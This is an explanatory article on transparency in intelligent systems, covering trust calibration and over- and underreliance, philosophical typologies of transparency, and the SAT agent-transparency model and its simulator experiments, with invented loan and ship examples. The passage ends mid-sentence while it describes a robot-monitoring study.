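# Transparency in intelligent systems: what it means and how design guidelines apply it

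## Why users struggle to judge intelligent systems

Intelligent systems are software that infers, predicts, recommends, generates or acts under uncertainty, such as music recommenders, spam filters, chatbots and AI agents. In research on these systems, "transparency" is an umbrella term. It most often means that people can see into a system well enough to understand, judge or contest it, though some researchers use it for a tool that works so fluently that the user stops noticing it. The subject belongs mainly to human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and how designers can make them easier and safer to use.

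Disclosure, explanation and interpretability are distinct. Disclosure means telling people facts about a system, such as its purpose, its data, its limits or the fact that it is AI. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, or of how it works in general. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the underlying model's own decision process. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, give regression and decision trees as examples of models that people can follow. They contrast these with deep neural networks, which pass data through so many weighted nodes that nobody could take in the information even if the developer supplied all of it. So a company can disclose a great deal about a neural network and explain every output without making the network interpretable.

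Designers use all of these to help users decide whether to accept what the software produces. Users face this decision repeatedly and often make it badly, partly because of the software itself.

### Software that breaks the older rules

Usability principles date from a time when most programs did the same thing every time. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reduced the existing advice to nine short principles, including "Be consistent" and "Prevent errors". Both remain in the list of ten in UX Tigers' *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*, as "Consistency and Standards" and "Error Prevention". A word processor can satisfy both fairly well because its save command works the same way every time, and greyed-out buttons stop users from choosing actions that make no sense.

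*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) points out that intelligent systems have trouble with both principles. Their components are probabilistic, and their behaviour can change with small differences in lighting or background noise, even when the situation seems the same to the user. An autocomplete feature may suggest different words for the same text after an update to its language model, and two people who type the same query into a search engine can get different results because of personalisation. Much of this variation is deliberate and useful, since a recommender has to learn about its user to work well. But it makes it harder to get to know a tool in the ordinary way, by trying something, seeing what happens and expecting the same result next time.

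A system that makes inferences under uncertainty will also produce some false positives and false negatives. Its designer cannot know in advance which outputs will be wrong, and so cannot block these errors the way the designer of a conventional form can list and block most user mistakes. The user usually has to catch them afterwards.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, so the style of an answer gives users no warning. Its examples include lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. An answer may also be partly right, or may concern a matter, such as a career choice, that has no agreed standard of correctness. For the same paper, three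 language models sorted 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to identify those in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking. Such reports grew in number between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of all incidents. They depend on what people notice and choose to submit, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but they do suggest that it predates chatbots.

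### Mental models, trust and reliance

Users also struggle because they can bring the wrong mental model, which is a person's own understanding of how a system works and how their actions affect it. The *People + AI Guidebook*, from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, explains that users base this model on how they already do the task. Someone who labels email by hand will tend to assume that an automatic labeller also reads each message and thinks about its meaning, when the software may instead use the time of day or the length of the message. A photo app may find a friend in most of her pictures but miss those that show her from the back, a mistake few people who know her would make. Advertising that promises "AI magic" makes these misunderstandings worse. Even an accurate mental model can go out of date, since the product may adapt with use.

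Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. It is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. The standard account of how the two relate is Lee and See's (2004) *Trust in automation*, a review of research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automated controls. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. On this account, trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may leave it off because they are confident in their own skill.

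Lee and See examined two opposite failures in how people rely on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See consider reliance appropriate when it avoids both failures because trust matches what the automation can do. They therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

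Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration, and they add two refinements that later writers sometimes omit. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, someone trusts a system that is right half the time nearly as much as one that is almost always right. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, as when a traveller trusts a translation app for menus but not for contracts. To develop this kind of trust, people need information about the automation's performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They accept that simpler and less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice if people can judge it more accurately.

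People's trust also depends on things that carry no such information. In one experiment that Lee and See review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal photograph made it seem less so. Competing tasks also make systems harder to judge. People whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while people who had other work to do missed many more, and experienced pilots did no better than novices at catching them.

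People may say they trust a system more or less than their behaviour suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reported trusting a system and then did not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much on advice from either. Questionnaire scores are therefore a poor guide to what people will do with a system's output, and a worse guide to whether they will respond to it correctly.

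Some philosophers would object to speaking of "trust" in AI at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But on the accounts Ryan favours, trusting a person also requires being open to betrayal and believing that the other will act out of goodwill or a sense of commitment. AI has no such motives, so people can only rely on it. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that people can rely on medical AI but not trust it, and Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues that trust between people serves a function that is missing when the other party is a machine.

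Everett and colleagues reply that, even if the philosophers are right, evidence indicates that people do treat AI as something to trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Researchers can therefore study how this attitude affects behaviour without taking a side in the philosophical debate. Ryan's point about responsibility still stands, because it concerns who should answer for a failure, not how users feel.

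### Counting good and bad reliance

Overreliance means following a system's wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting its right ones. Trust calibration means matching trust to what the system can do, so that users follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. These concepts are easy to confuse with simply trusting a system more or less.

Suppose a system gives the right output in 80 of 100 cases. A user accepts 78 of the 80 right outputs and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. The designers then add a general warning that the system can make mistakes. The user becomes warier of all outputs, and accepts 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The last column of the table shows what might happen if the designers instead added a cue that marks the kind of case in which the system tends to fail.

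| Invented example | No warning | General warning | Cue on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 78 | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 17 | 15 | 10 |
| All outputs accepted (of 100) | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Underreliance | 2.5% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Overreliance | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | 43.75 points |

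The general warning cuts total acceptance from 95 to 85, but it doesn't make the user any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The user accepted 97.5% of right outputs and 85% of wrong ones before the warning, and 87.5% and 75% after it, so the gap stayed at 12.5 points. A designer worried about overreliance could mistake this lower trust for better calibration. The cue on hard cases reduces acceptance by the same amount, but it also makes the user more discerning.

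With the warning, the user accepts 85 outputs instead of 95, which is closer to the system's true accuracy of 80%, so the user's view of the system as a whole has improved. This helps very little with the next case, because resolution in Lee and See's sense has not changed. The warning makes the user reject ten more outputs, of which two are wrong and eight are right. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, which could easily be true of a cancer diagnosis but is hard to believe of a song.

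Reliance is hard to measure because a user who accepts a system's advice might have reached the same answer alone. Researchers therefore often record the user's own decision before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies cases by whether users change a right answer to match wrong advice (overreliance) or keep it, and whether they change a wrong answer to match right advice or keep it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts only cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. Studies that don't record first answers estimate the effect of advice by comparing people who received it with a control group that did not.

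The choice of denominator can change the figures greatly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on teams that answered questions with help from AI, reports underreliance in 3.9% of the opportunities for help and overreliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans had started out right. These rates can't be compared directly with the invented 85%, which divides by all wrong outputs, including those on which the user had no answer of their own. Averages also hide the dangerous cases, such as when the AI models in that experiment agreed on a wrong answer and overreliance rose above 10%.

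Trust scores don't show any of this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Only 22 of the 729 search results met all their criteria. They excluded several studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Twenty of the 22 papers used novices, so even the better evidence is less informative about experts at work.

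### Guidelines and how evaluators apply them

Designers cannot run an experiment for every screen, so much of the practical advice they get comes as guidelines. A design guideline is a short rule of action that someone can check against an interface. Amershi and colleagues, who wrote a set for Microsoft, required each rule to start with a verb, be about three to ten words long and have a one-sentence clarification. They also banned conjunctions. They split one early draft rule, "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal", into three because an evaluator could not say whether a product complied if it was easy to dismiss but impossible to correct.

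Heuristic evaluation is the usual way to check an interface against design guidelines. Several evaluators work alone from the same list of guidelines and record every violation they find, and someone then merges their reports. Nielsen and Molich tested the method in four experiments, on a Danish videotex service, a paper design for a telephone directory and two telephone voice systems. The average evaluator found only 51% of the known problems in the easiest interface and 20% in the hardest, and doing well on one evaluation was only weakly related to doing well on the next. But different people missed different problems, so Nielsen and Molich expected the pooled reports of five evaluators to cover about two thirds of them. They recommended using three to five evaluators and keeping them apart until each had finished, so that they would not influence one another's findings.

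Inspection is cheap and works on a sketch, before any software exists, but it rests on judgement. Nielsen and Molich ran no conventional user tests to confirm that the problems on their lists troubled real users, and they advised against relying on inspection alone. The method has further limits with intelligent systems. An evaluator can confirm that a screen states an error rate, but cannot tell by inspection whether users who read it go on to reject more of the wrong outputs. Some rules also concern behaviour that unfolds over weeks. One practitioner who tried Amershi and colleagues' guidelines said a rule about adapting cautiously was hard to assess in a single session.

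## What researchers mean by transparency

To check whether an interface is transparent, an evaluator has to know what transparency means. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and listed several things that developers should trace, explain and communicate. But the group never defined the word, as Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out in *Varieties of Transparency*. Other researchers have defined it, but some of their definitions would lead evaluators to opposite verdicts on the same product.

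### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

Andrada and colleagues draw on two largely separate debates about transparency. Writers on AI ethics want to see into a system to learn how it reached a decision or whether it is biased, which Andrada and colleagues call reflective transparency. Philosophers of mind and technology use the same word for seeing through a tool. A skilled carpenter, for example, attends to the nail and is barely aware of the hammer. Andrada and colleagues call this transparency-in-use, and the idea goes back to Martin Heidegger's 1927 discussion of tools. Computer scientists often mean something similar when they call a process transparent because users never notice it. A programmer who promises a transparent update and a regulator who demands a transparent algorithm may therefore want nearly opposite things.

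Reflective transparency has three kinds on this account. Information transparency means disclosing information, such as a system's algorithms and training data, that helps people judge whether the system is fair, safe or fit for its purpose. A lender does some of this when it publishes the factors in its credit score. Material transparency concerns the hardware, energy and labour behind the software. Andrada and colleagues cite an estimate that training some AI systems emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes, which nobody could learn by reading the code. Transformational transparency concerns how a system changes the people who use it. Someone who has followed satellite navigation for years may have become worse at finding the way without it, and may not notice until it is unavailable.

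It is debatable whether all of this counts as transparency. A company's carbon accounts, for example, are just as useful if it makes cement as if it makes intelligent systems. Andrada and colleagues reply, in effect, that people do ask for such facts when they demand transparency, and reasonably so. The case for including effects on the user seems stronger, because these bear directly on reliance. A driver who can no longer judge a route will struggle to notice when a navigation app has chosen a bad one.

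Transparency-in-use depends on the user's skill as well as the design. Andrada and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Heersmink's distinction between representational transparency, which is how easily a person can interpret what a device displays, and procedural transparency, which is how fluently the person can operate it. A new user of a navigation app might understand its map immediately but struggle to add a stop. After a month of use, the same app may be transparent in both respects without any change to its design.

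### Whether one brings the other

Wheeler (2019), whom Andrada and colleagues quote, argued that each property can occur without the other, which he calls a double dissociation. An engineer may understand exactly how a device works but be unable to act fluently through it because it is broken. A person may also use a phone effortlessly without knowing what goes on inside it.

The first half of the argument relies on a breakdown, but Wheeler's conclusion also holds for devices that work. A person can memorise the position of every key on a keyboard and still type badly, because fluency comes from practice. The argument shows only that neither property guarantees the other. It leaves open whether increasing one tends to reduce the other, which is what a designer would most like to know.

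Andrada and colleagues think reflective transparency and transparency-in-use compete, at least at the moment of action. Reflective transparency requires some conscious thought about the system, while transparency-in-use requires attention to shift from the system to the task. They doubt that a technology can offer a high degree of both at once, but it can offer them at different times. Their main example is Google Maps. A driver needs the app not to be distracting, and Andrada and colleagues suggest that obtrusive alerts about road conditions or route changes would probably be dangerous. When planning a trip at home, the same person can safely look into why the algorithm selects one road over another and adjust how it does so.

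Many systems offer only fluency. Andrada and colleagues describe EdgeRank, the Facebook algorithm that selected which posts people saw, as practically invisible in use. People easily kept up with their friends through it but could see little of how it chose posts and had few ways to change its choices. Some industrial decision-support systems are probably open to inspection but awkward to operate. A system can also be poor in both respects, in which case people will struggle most when it misbehaves.

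Andrada and colleagues connect this to human agency, the capacity to act. They distinguish basic agency, which is being able to do things, from strong agency, which is being able to reflect on one's conduct, plan it and reorganise it over time. Fluent tools support basic agency, while strong agency needs reflective transparency, because people can hardly reconsider their relationship with a tool if they cannot see how it influences them. Either property can also hinder agency. Too much information at a bad moment can stop people from acting, and a very smooth tool may influence them for years without their questioning it. They conclude that the AI systems people use all the time should provide some fluency and some reflective transparency.

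The paper argues from examples and is fairly modest in its claims. It cautions that the two forms of agency may be more intertwined than the distinction suggests, and that the right mix for supporting trust may differ from the right mix for supporting agency. Competition for attention is also a matter of degree. A spoken "road closed ahead" takes a second to hear and may save twenty minutes. How much attention a given display takes has to be tested, and researchers have studied this in simulators with people who supervise machines.

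### What there is to see

Most other accounts leave transparency-in-use aside and divide reflective transparency into types. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley (2020) separates outward transparency, which concerns a system's relation to developers, users and the media, from functional transparency, which concerns its inner workings.

Outward transparency can mean openness about the values and motives behind a system, including how its owner makes money from it. It can also mean an honest account of what the system can do. Walmsley's counterexample is a 2019 *New Scientist* tweet announcing that AI simulations had made it possible to predict the future. A third meaning is that users know they are dealing with software. The airline Aer Lingus answered customers' first messages on Twitter with a bot that did not identify itself unless asked.

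Functional transparency divides into type and token. Walmsley illustrates both with COMPAS, software that some American courts consult to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. It bases its score on 137 questions, such as how often the person has moved house in the past year. A prisoner seeking parole might ask how COMPAS weighs housing against education in general, and an answer would provide type functional transparency. The prisoner might also ask why COMPAS gave them a score of 80%, and an answer would provide token functional transparency. If people know the general weighting and the prisoner's answers, they can work out why the prisoner got that score. But they may sometimes be able to explain the score without the general weighting, for example if the prisoner scored very high on a handful of key measures.

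Walmsley thinks that honesty is enough for outward transparency, but that functional transparency may be impossible for systems that learn their own rules from huge datasets. The first claim seems too optimistic about describing what a system can do. A company that has never measured how often its product fails can't tell customers how reliable it is, even if the company is honest.

Functional transparency may also sometimes be undesirable. Job applicants who learned that a screening program favoured certain universities could add "Oxford" or "Cambridge" to their CVs in invisible white text. And developers often use machine learning because they do not know in advance which considerations matter, so requiring them to fully understand the rules could remove the reason for using it.

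Where functional transparency is unavailable, Walmsley tentatively proposes contestability: people should be able to challenge an output even if nobody can explain it. A human could review the decision, for example, although the reviewer may be slow or have biases too. A person can show that a decision is wrong without knowing how the system reached it. This works well when they can point to a fact, such as an incorrect salary in a loan application. It works less well for COMPAS, since no prisoner can prove in advance that they will not commit a crime. Walmsley observes that officials can usually defend a single unfair decision with some plausible reason. A prisoner who does not know which answers raised the score will find it hard to rebut that reason.

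Unfairness to a whole group is easier to detect. Walmsley cites a 2016 analysis by Angwin and colleagues, who found that among people who did not go on to reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as white people to be labeled higher risk by COMPAS. The developer treats its calculations as a trade secret, so outsiders had neither type nor token functional transparency. They still found evidence of unfair treatment by comparing scores with whether people later reoffended.

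Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), is concerned with scientists rather than prisoners. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider detect about 600 million particle collisions a second and keep roughly 100 of them. Some physicists object to using deep learning for this sorting because they could not reconstruct why the software had thrown a collision away. Creel divides what they might want to know into three:

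- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, including its hardware and input data.

None of these kinds of transparency guarantees the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages with quite different parts, so someone may understand the algorithm but not the code. A program can also lose functional transparency even when humans wrote every line. Climate modellers combine separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and add "kludges", local fixes that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. With enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm in its documentation.

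A simpler way to divide transparency is by what is made transparent. *Transparency of What?* distinguishes use transparency (an algorithm's goals and uses), data transparency (the sources, processing and quality of its data), model transparency (how the model functions) and decision transparency (the rationale for its decisions). Under this scheme, the methods of explainable AI, the research field that tries to make models and their outputs understandable, contribute only to model and decision transparency. A developer could therefore apply every such method and still leave people ignorant of where the data came from.

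Data can matter more than code for transparency. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz (2020) note that harmful patterns can emerge from how an algorithm and its data interact, and that a reviewer is very unlikely to find them by reading the code.

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, divide transparency by when people receive the information. Prospective transparency tells users beforehand how a system processes data and reaches decisions in general, while retrospective transparency lets them find out afterwards how and why it reached a particular decision. Both have roots in European data protection law. Felzmann and colleagues add that explaining a decision afterwards neither justifies it nor protects anyone from its consequences. They discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt that organisations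 should have to justify certain risky inferences about people before acting on them.

### Transparent to whom, and for what

All of these divisions concern what there is to know more than who is supposed to know it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers sometimes treat transparency as a property of a system and sometimes as a fact about what people are in a position to know. On the second, relational view, a system is always transparent to someone and for some purpose.

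Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, give the fullest version. They define transparency as a state of affairs in which an audience A has the information about some object X that it needs for a purpose P. The information must meet four conditions:

1. It is available, meaning that it exists at all.
2. It is accessible, so the audience can obtain it. A vendor's refusal to release a model fails this condition, and a footnote that no search engine finds may fail it too.
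3. It is understandable to the audience in question. Something that an expert could grasp may still be opaque to everyone else.
4. It is relevant, which means that it answers the question the audience has.

Transparency becomes moral transparency when the purpose is to work out how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. Suppose a rejected loan applicant wants to contest the decision. X is the reason for the rejection, A is the applicant or an adviser, and a short statement of what would have changed the result may be enough. That statement would be almost useless to a civil rights group that wants to know whether the same credit-scoring tool discriminates. The group would need information about the training data, the lender's procedures and the scores given to different groups of people, almost none of which would help the applicant.

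Hayes and colleagues therefore distinguish transparency from openness. Openness is the attitude of an organisation that intends to disclose information. An open organisation can give people masses of documents that they cannot interpret, and a secretive one can become more transparent when someone leaks its files, as Edward Snowden did with the US National Security Agency's. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford similarly criticise the assumption that being able to see a system lets people know how it works and govern it. Kemper and Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom?* that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience.

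Under this definition, moral transparency need not include an explanation of the algorithm. Hayes and colleagues accept that it may be enough to demonstrate that a tool will do no harm, and that sometimes only a trusted auditor should see the confidential details. This sensibly protects personal data and trade secrets, but an auditor might correctly conclude that a credit-scoring tool treats groups fairly while an applicant still has no idea why the bank turned them down. The tool would then be morally transparent to the auditor but not to the applicant. The definition describes this situation precisely, but somebody still has to decide which audience's purposes count.

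Felzmann and colleagues focus on the relationship between the provider and the user. They see transparency as an act of communication, and they think part of its value lies in showing that the provider is trustworthy and willing to answer for its conduct. Users may reasonably interpret the same statement differently depending on who makes it. Felzmann and colleagues found that Google's privacy policy gave detailed information about the types of data the company collected but only vague statements about what it did with them. They suspect that such selective disclosure helps to hide the more troubling uses.

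A signal can raise trust without justifying it, as with the formal author photograph described in Lee and See's review. Felzmann and colleagues argue that people should judge the provider's wider record as well as its latest statement. This is good advice for regulators and journalists, but few users have time to follow it.

In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) describe what can go wrong between a system and its audience. Their facets are explanation, mediation (the words, pictures and interfaces that convey the explanation), literacy (what the audience can do with it) and the legal trade-off between disclosure and other interests. For example, a bank's engineers might be able to calculate how much each factor contributed to a loan refusal, but the bank shows the result as a chart that makes the longest bar look like the only cause. The applicant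 does not know what a debt ratio is, and the vendor's contract forbids the bank to release the weights. Improving the engineers' calculation would not solve any of these problems for the applicant.

Larsson and colleagues are wary of treating literacy as the remedy. It can empower people, but a policy that relies on it may shift scrutiny from companies and authorities to individual users. Expertise does not fully protect people either, since they cite a study in which data scientists overtrusted and misused visual explanations of models. The fourth facet, the law, mostly determines how much transparency is allowed, so it may be better thought of as a limit on the other three.

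### How the divisions compare

The table uses four of these divisions to sort questions people might ask about an invented loan-scoring system. Some of the placements are debatable.

| Question | Into or through | Outward or functional | Object | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the bank use scoring software? | Information | Outward | Use | Prospective |
| Am I writing to a person or a program? | Information | Outward | Use | Prospective |
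| Whose past loans did the developer train it on? | Information | Functional | Data | Prospective |
| How much does a missed payment count in general? | Information | Functional (type) | Model | Prospective |
| Why did it refuse this application? | Information | Functional (token) | Decision | Retrospective |
| How much electricity did training use? | Material | No clear place | No clear place | Either |
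| Have loan officers become worse at judging alone? | Transformational | No clear place | No clear place | Retrospective |
| Can an officer use it without thinking about the screen? | Transparency-in-use | No place | No place | No place |

The divisions match most closely for general rules and single decisions. A question about how the system treats missed payments concerns a type, a model and something the bank can explain in advance. A question about one refusal concerns a token, a decision and something that has already happened. Because of this overlap, people can often use the terms interchangeably without much harm.

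People may want general or specific information either before or after a decision, although Felzmann and colleagues tie general information to the time before it and specific information to the time after. For example, an auditor may want the general weights behind thousands of past decisions after a scandal, while a customer may want to know what score the bank would give them, and why, before applying.

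Walmsley uses "functional" for everything about a system's inner workings, while Creel uses it only for knowledge of the algorithm. Suppose a memory fault changes an applicant's score from 60 to 80. Someone who knows the algorithm and the applicant's answers can explain why the score should have been 60, but they need what Creel calls run transparency to explain the 80. In Walmsley's terms, they have type functional transparency but lack token functional transparency, which knowing the general rule and the answers would normally provide.

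Other differences would change an evaluator's verdict. Creel leaves out opacity that results from secrecy or from a user's lack of expertise, because the paper is about what puzzles skilled people who have access. A short scoring formula that a company keeps secret could be fully transparent in Creel's sense, since its programmers understand it completely, but Hayes and colleagues would call it opaque to the applicant, who cannot obtain it. They also exclude the sense in which a tool becomes transparent when its users stop noticing it, a quality that Andrada and colleagues would count as a merit. An evaluator needs to settle which sense a guideline uses before deciding whether a product complies.

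### What definitions of explainability leave out

People who run user studies tend to write about explainability, which is roughly a system's capacity to make itself or its outputs understandable. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles reporting 121 such studies. They collected the definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "explainable AI" and sorted the frequent words in them by topic: where an explanation is needed, why it is needed, whom it is for, what it contains and how it reaches the user.

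They found that the definitions dealt mainly with models and systems and largely left out how developers prepare data. The definitions also referred to a generic "user" or "human", although a doctor, a manager and a patient need different things from an explanation. Only 34 of the 121 studies reported how much their participants knew about AI. Researchers also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Some limited it to the features that influenced an output, while others included anything that makes AI easier to understand.

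Counting words is a rough method, since an article may use only "user" in its definition but describe its users carefully elsewhere. The literature search also ended in February 2024, and only four of the interactive interfaces in the review were chatbots. Even so, the gaps match concepts from the philosophical work. The missing attention to data corresponds to data transparency, and the generic user to the audience that Hayes and colleagues require a definition to name.

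Perhaps the most consequential difference between definitions of explainability is their purpose. Some present it as a way to build trust, and others as a way to help people understand how a system reasons. Zhang and colleagues point out that these purposes imply different relationships between people and systems, and they recommend that researchers state which one they intend before choosing a design or a measure. For example, an explanation that makes users accept more outputs, both right and wrong, may count as a success if the purpose is to build trust but a failure if it is to help people understand the system.

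## Operator models of transparency and the simulator experiments that tested them

People who supervise robots, ships or power plants often have other work to do, and may have only seconds to decide whether to overrule the automation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to specify what these operators need to see, and have tested their answers in simulators. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments of this kind. They concern reflective transparency, not transparency-in-use. An agent in this literature is a robot or program that observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal.

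### The SAT model

The most common model in these experiments comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define agent transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information into three levels:

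- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered when planning.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, such as likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of these predictions.

The levels mirror Endsley's (1995) theory of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. Endsley divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. A driver perceives brake lights ahead, comprehends that traffic is queueing, and projects that the car will hit the queue unless it slows down. Information at the three SAT levels should likewise help an operator see what an agent is doing, understand why, and anticipate what will happen.

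The SAT model differs from Endsley's model in two ways. Endsley's model describes what a person knows about the whole situation, while the SAT model describes what a screen shows about one agent. Endsley's levels also build on one another, so nobody can project well without first perceiving and comprehending, but Chen and colleagues think an interface can sometimes skip a level. For example, an operator who is short of time might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

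Chen and colleagues put uncertainty at level 3 because predictions are rarely certain. But an agent can also be unsure about the present, such as whether a radar echo is a boat. Later experiments in the same research programme often treated uncertainty as a separate addition, and one used halos to show it around objects that a robot had already detected. Treating uncertainty separately seems more sensible than tying it to the future.

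Like Lee and See, Chen and colleagues want trust to match what the agent can do, not to rise in every case. In many experiments, researchers have nevertheless counted a rise in trust as a success.

### A ship's screen at each level

In an invented example, a cargo ship steers itself while a navigator supervises. Another vessel approaches from the port (left) side. Under the international collision regulations, when two motor vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, so the software predicts that the other vessel will turn. But that vessel is trawling, and the software has misclassified it as an ordinary motor vessel. The cargo ship must give way, because motor vessels must keep clear of vessels that are fishing.

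| Information | Endsley's counterpart | What the screen shows | What the navigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: state and plan | Perception | Course 090°, 14 knots. Plan: hold course and speed. | See that the ship will not turn, but not why |
| Level 2: reasoning | Comprehension | Vessel B is a motor vessel crossing from port. B must give way. | Look at B, notice the nets and realise that the software is wrong |
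| Level 3: projection | Projection | If B turns, it passes 0.8 miles away. If not, 0.1 miles away in 14 minutes. | Judge how serious an error would be and how long there is to act |
| Uncertainty | Any of the three | Type of vessel B: 70% sure. Distance if B does not turn: 0 to 0.3 miles. | Decide what to check first |

The reasoning is the most useful information in this case because it contains the mistake. If the software had identified the trawler correctly but misjudged its speed, the reasoning would look fine and the error would show in the projection. In both cases, the navigator also needs an independent source, such as a window or a camera, to check the screen against.

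Designers can convey much of this without text. Chen and colleagues describe a planning display that makes a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it could arrive, and changes the icon's opacity to show how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the closest vehicle. They found no settled method for showing uncertainty, but they suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, since people take more risks when they think in terms of losses. This advice is awkward for a theory of transparency because a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure are the same fact, so a designer who picks one to influence the operator is doing more than informing them.

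### Lyons's model and two-way transparency

The original SAT model is about what an agent shows of itself. Lyons's (2013) *Being Transparent about Transparency*, as van de Merwe and colleagues describe it, distinguishes robot-to-human information, which the machine gives about itself, from robot-of-human information, which concerns what the machine understands about the person. Lyons's model also has a team dimension, which covers who is responsible for which task. On the invented ship, this might be a line reading "Software steers, navigator controls speed". A navigator who wrongly believes that the software controls both could understand its reasoning perfectly and still cause an accident.

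*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises the SAT model so that the human and the agent each share their goals, reasoning and projections, and both keep track of who does what. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plans around three constraints. An operator who has read intelligence reports may know that one of the constraints no longer matters and tell the agent to ignore it. Without seeing the agent's reasoning, the operator might never realise that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

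Few experiments have tested the human side of this exchange. Of the 17 experimental studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used the SAT model and only one used Lyons's model. The display in that one study, designed for a self-driving car, showed when the autonomous mode was available, what the car was doing and why, and what it had perceived. Nearly all of this information goes from the machine to the person, so an interface based on the original SAT model could have included most of it.

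### Choosing between an agent's plans

In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), college students took part in a simulated mission with several unmanned vehicles. A simulated agent suggested which vehicles to use and which routes to take, and the students chose which plan to carry out. They saw basic plan information, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan and reasoning with projections and uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the students performed best when they saw all of this information. They were better at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones, and they trusted the agent more. They took no longer to decide and reported no greater workload.

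This is better calibration in the strict sense, but Mercado and colleagues added projections and uncertainty together, so they could not tell which had helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task. The 2018 paper describes their study as a replication that separated the two, and reports that performance was again highest when the screen showed everything, including uncertainty. This time the students took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. A few extra seconds could matter a great deal when one ship is closing on another, though they may not when an operator is planning a patrol.

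Both experiments added transparency levels cumulatively, as did the other studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, so none of them could test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a hurried operator may do well with the plan and its predicted outcome but without the reasoning. This matters to designers because the reasoning often takes up the most space on the screen.

### Watching a robot

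Results are weaker when people only watch. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 students to monitor a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The robot appeared as an icon moving along a fixed route on a map. Each student belonged to one of three groups of 15:

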